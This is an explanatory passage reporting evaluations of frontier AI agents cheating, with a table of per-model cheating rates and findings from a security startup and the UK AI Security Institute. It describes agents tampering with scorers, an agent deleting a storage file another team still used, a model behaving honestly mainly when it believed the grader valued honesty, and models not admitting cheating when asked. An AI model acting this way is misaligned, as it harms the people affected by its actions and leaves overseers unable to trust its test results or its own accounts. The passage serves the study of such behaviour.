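In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
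|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Two models from the same company have cheating rates of 8.0% and 62.8%, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training with rewards. But we can infer little about motive from these rates, partly because Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. The definition includes tampering with the scorer, but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been trying to get a good score, or trying to finish the job and careless about how.

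A low cheating rate is also hard to interpret, although it benefits users whatever the model's reasons. The late version of o3 kept its promises 91% of the time when it believed that its grader valued honesty. A model like that could do well on Gray Swan's test if it guessed what the test was for.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its hacking tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each did 475 runs and tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of them (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, tried to cheat in 60 runs, or 12.6%. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't necessarily mean that a model intends to deceive. It also found that models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and that reading their written reasoning didn't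 reveal every case.
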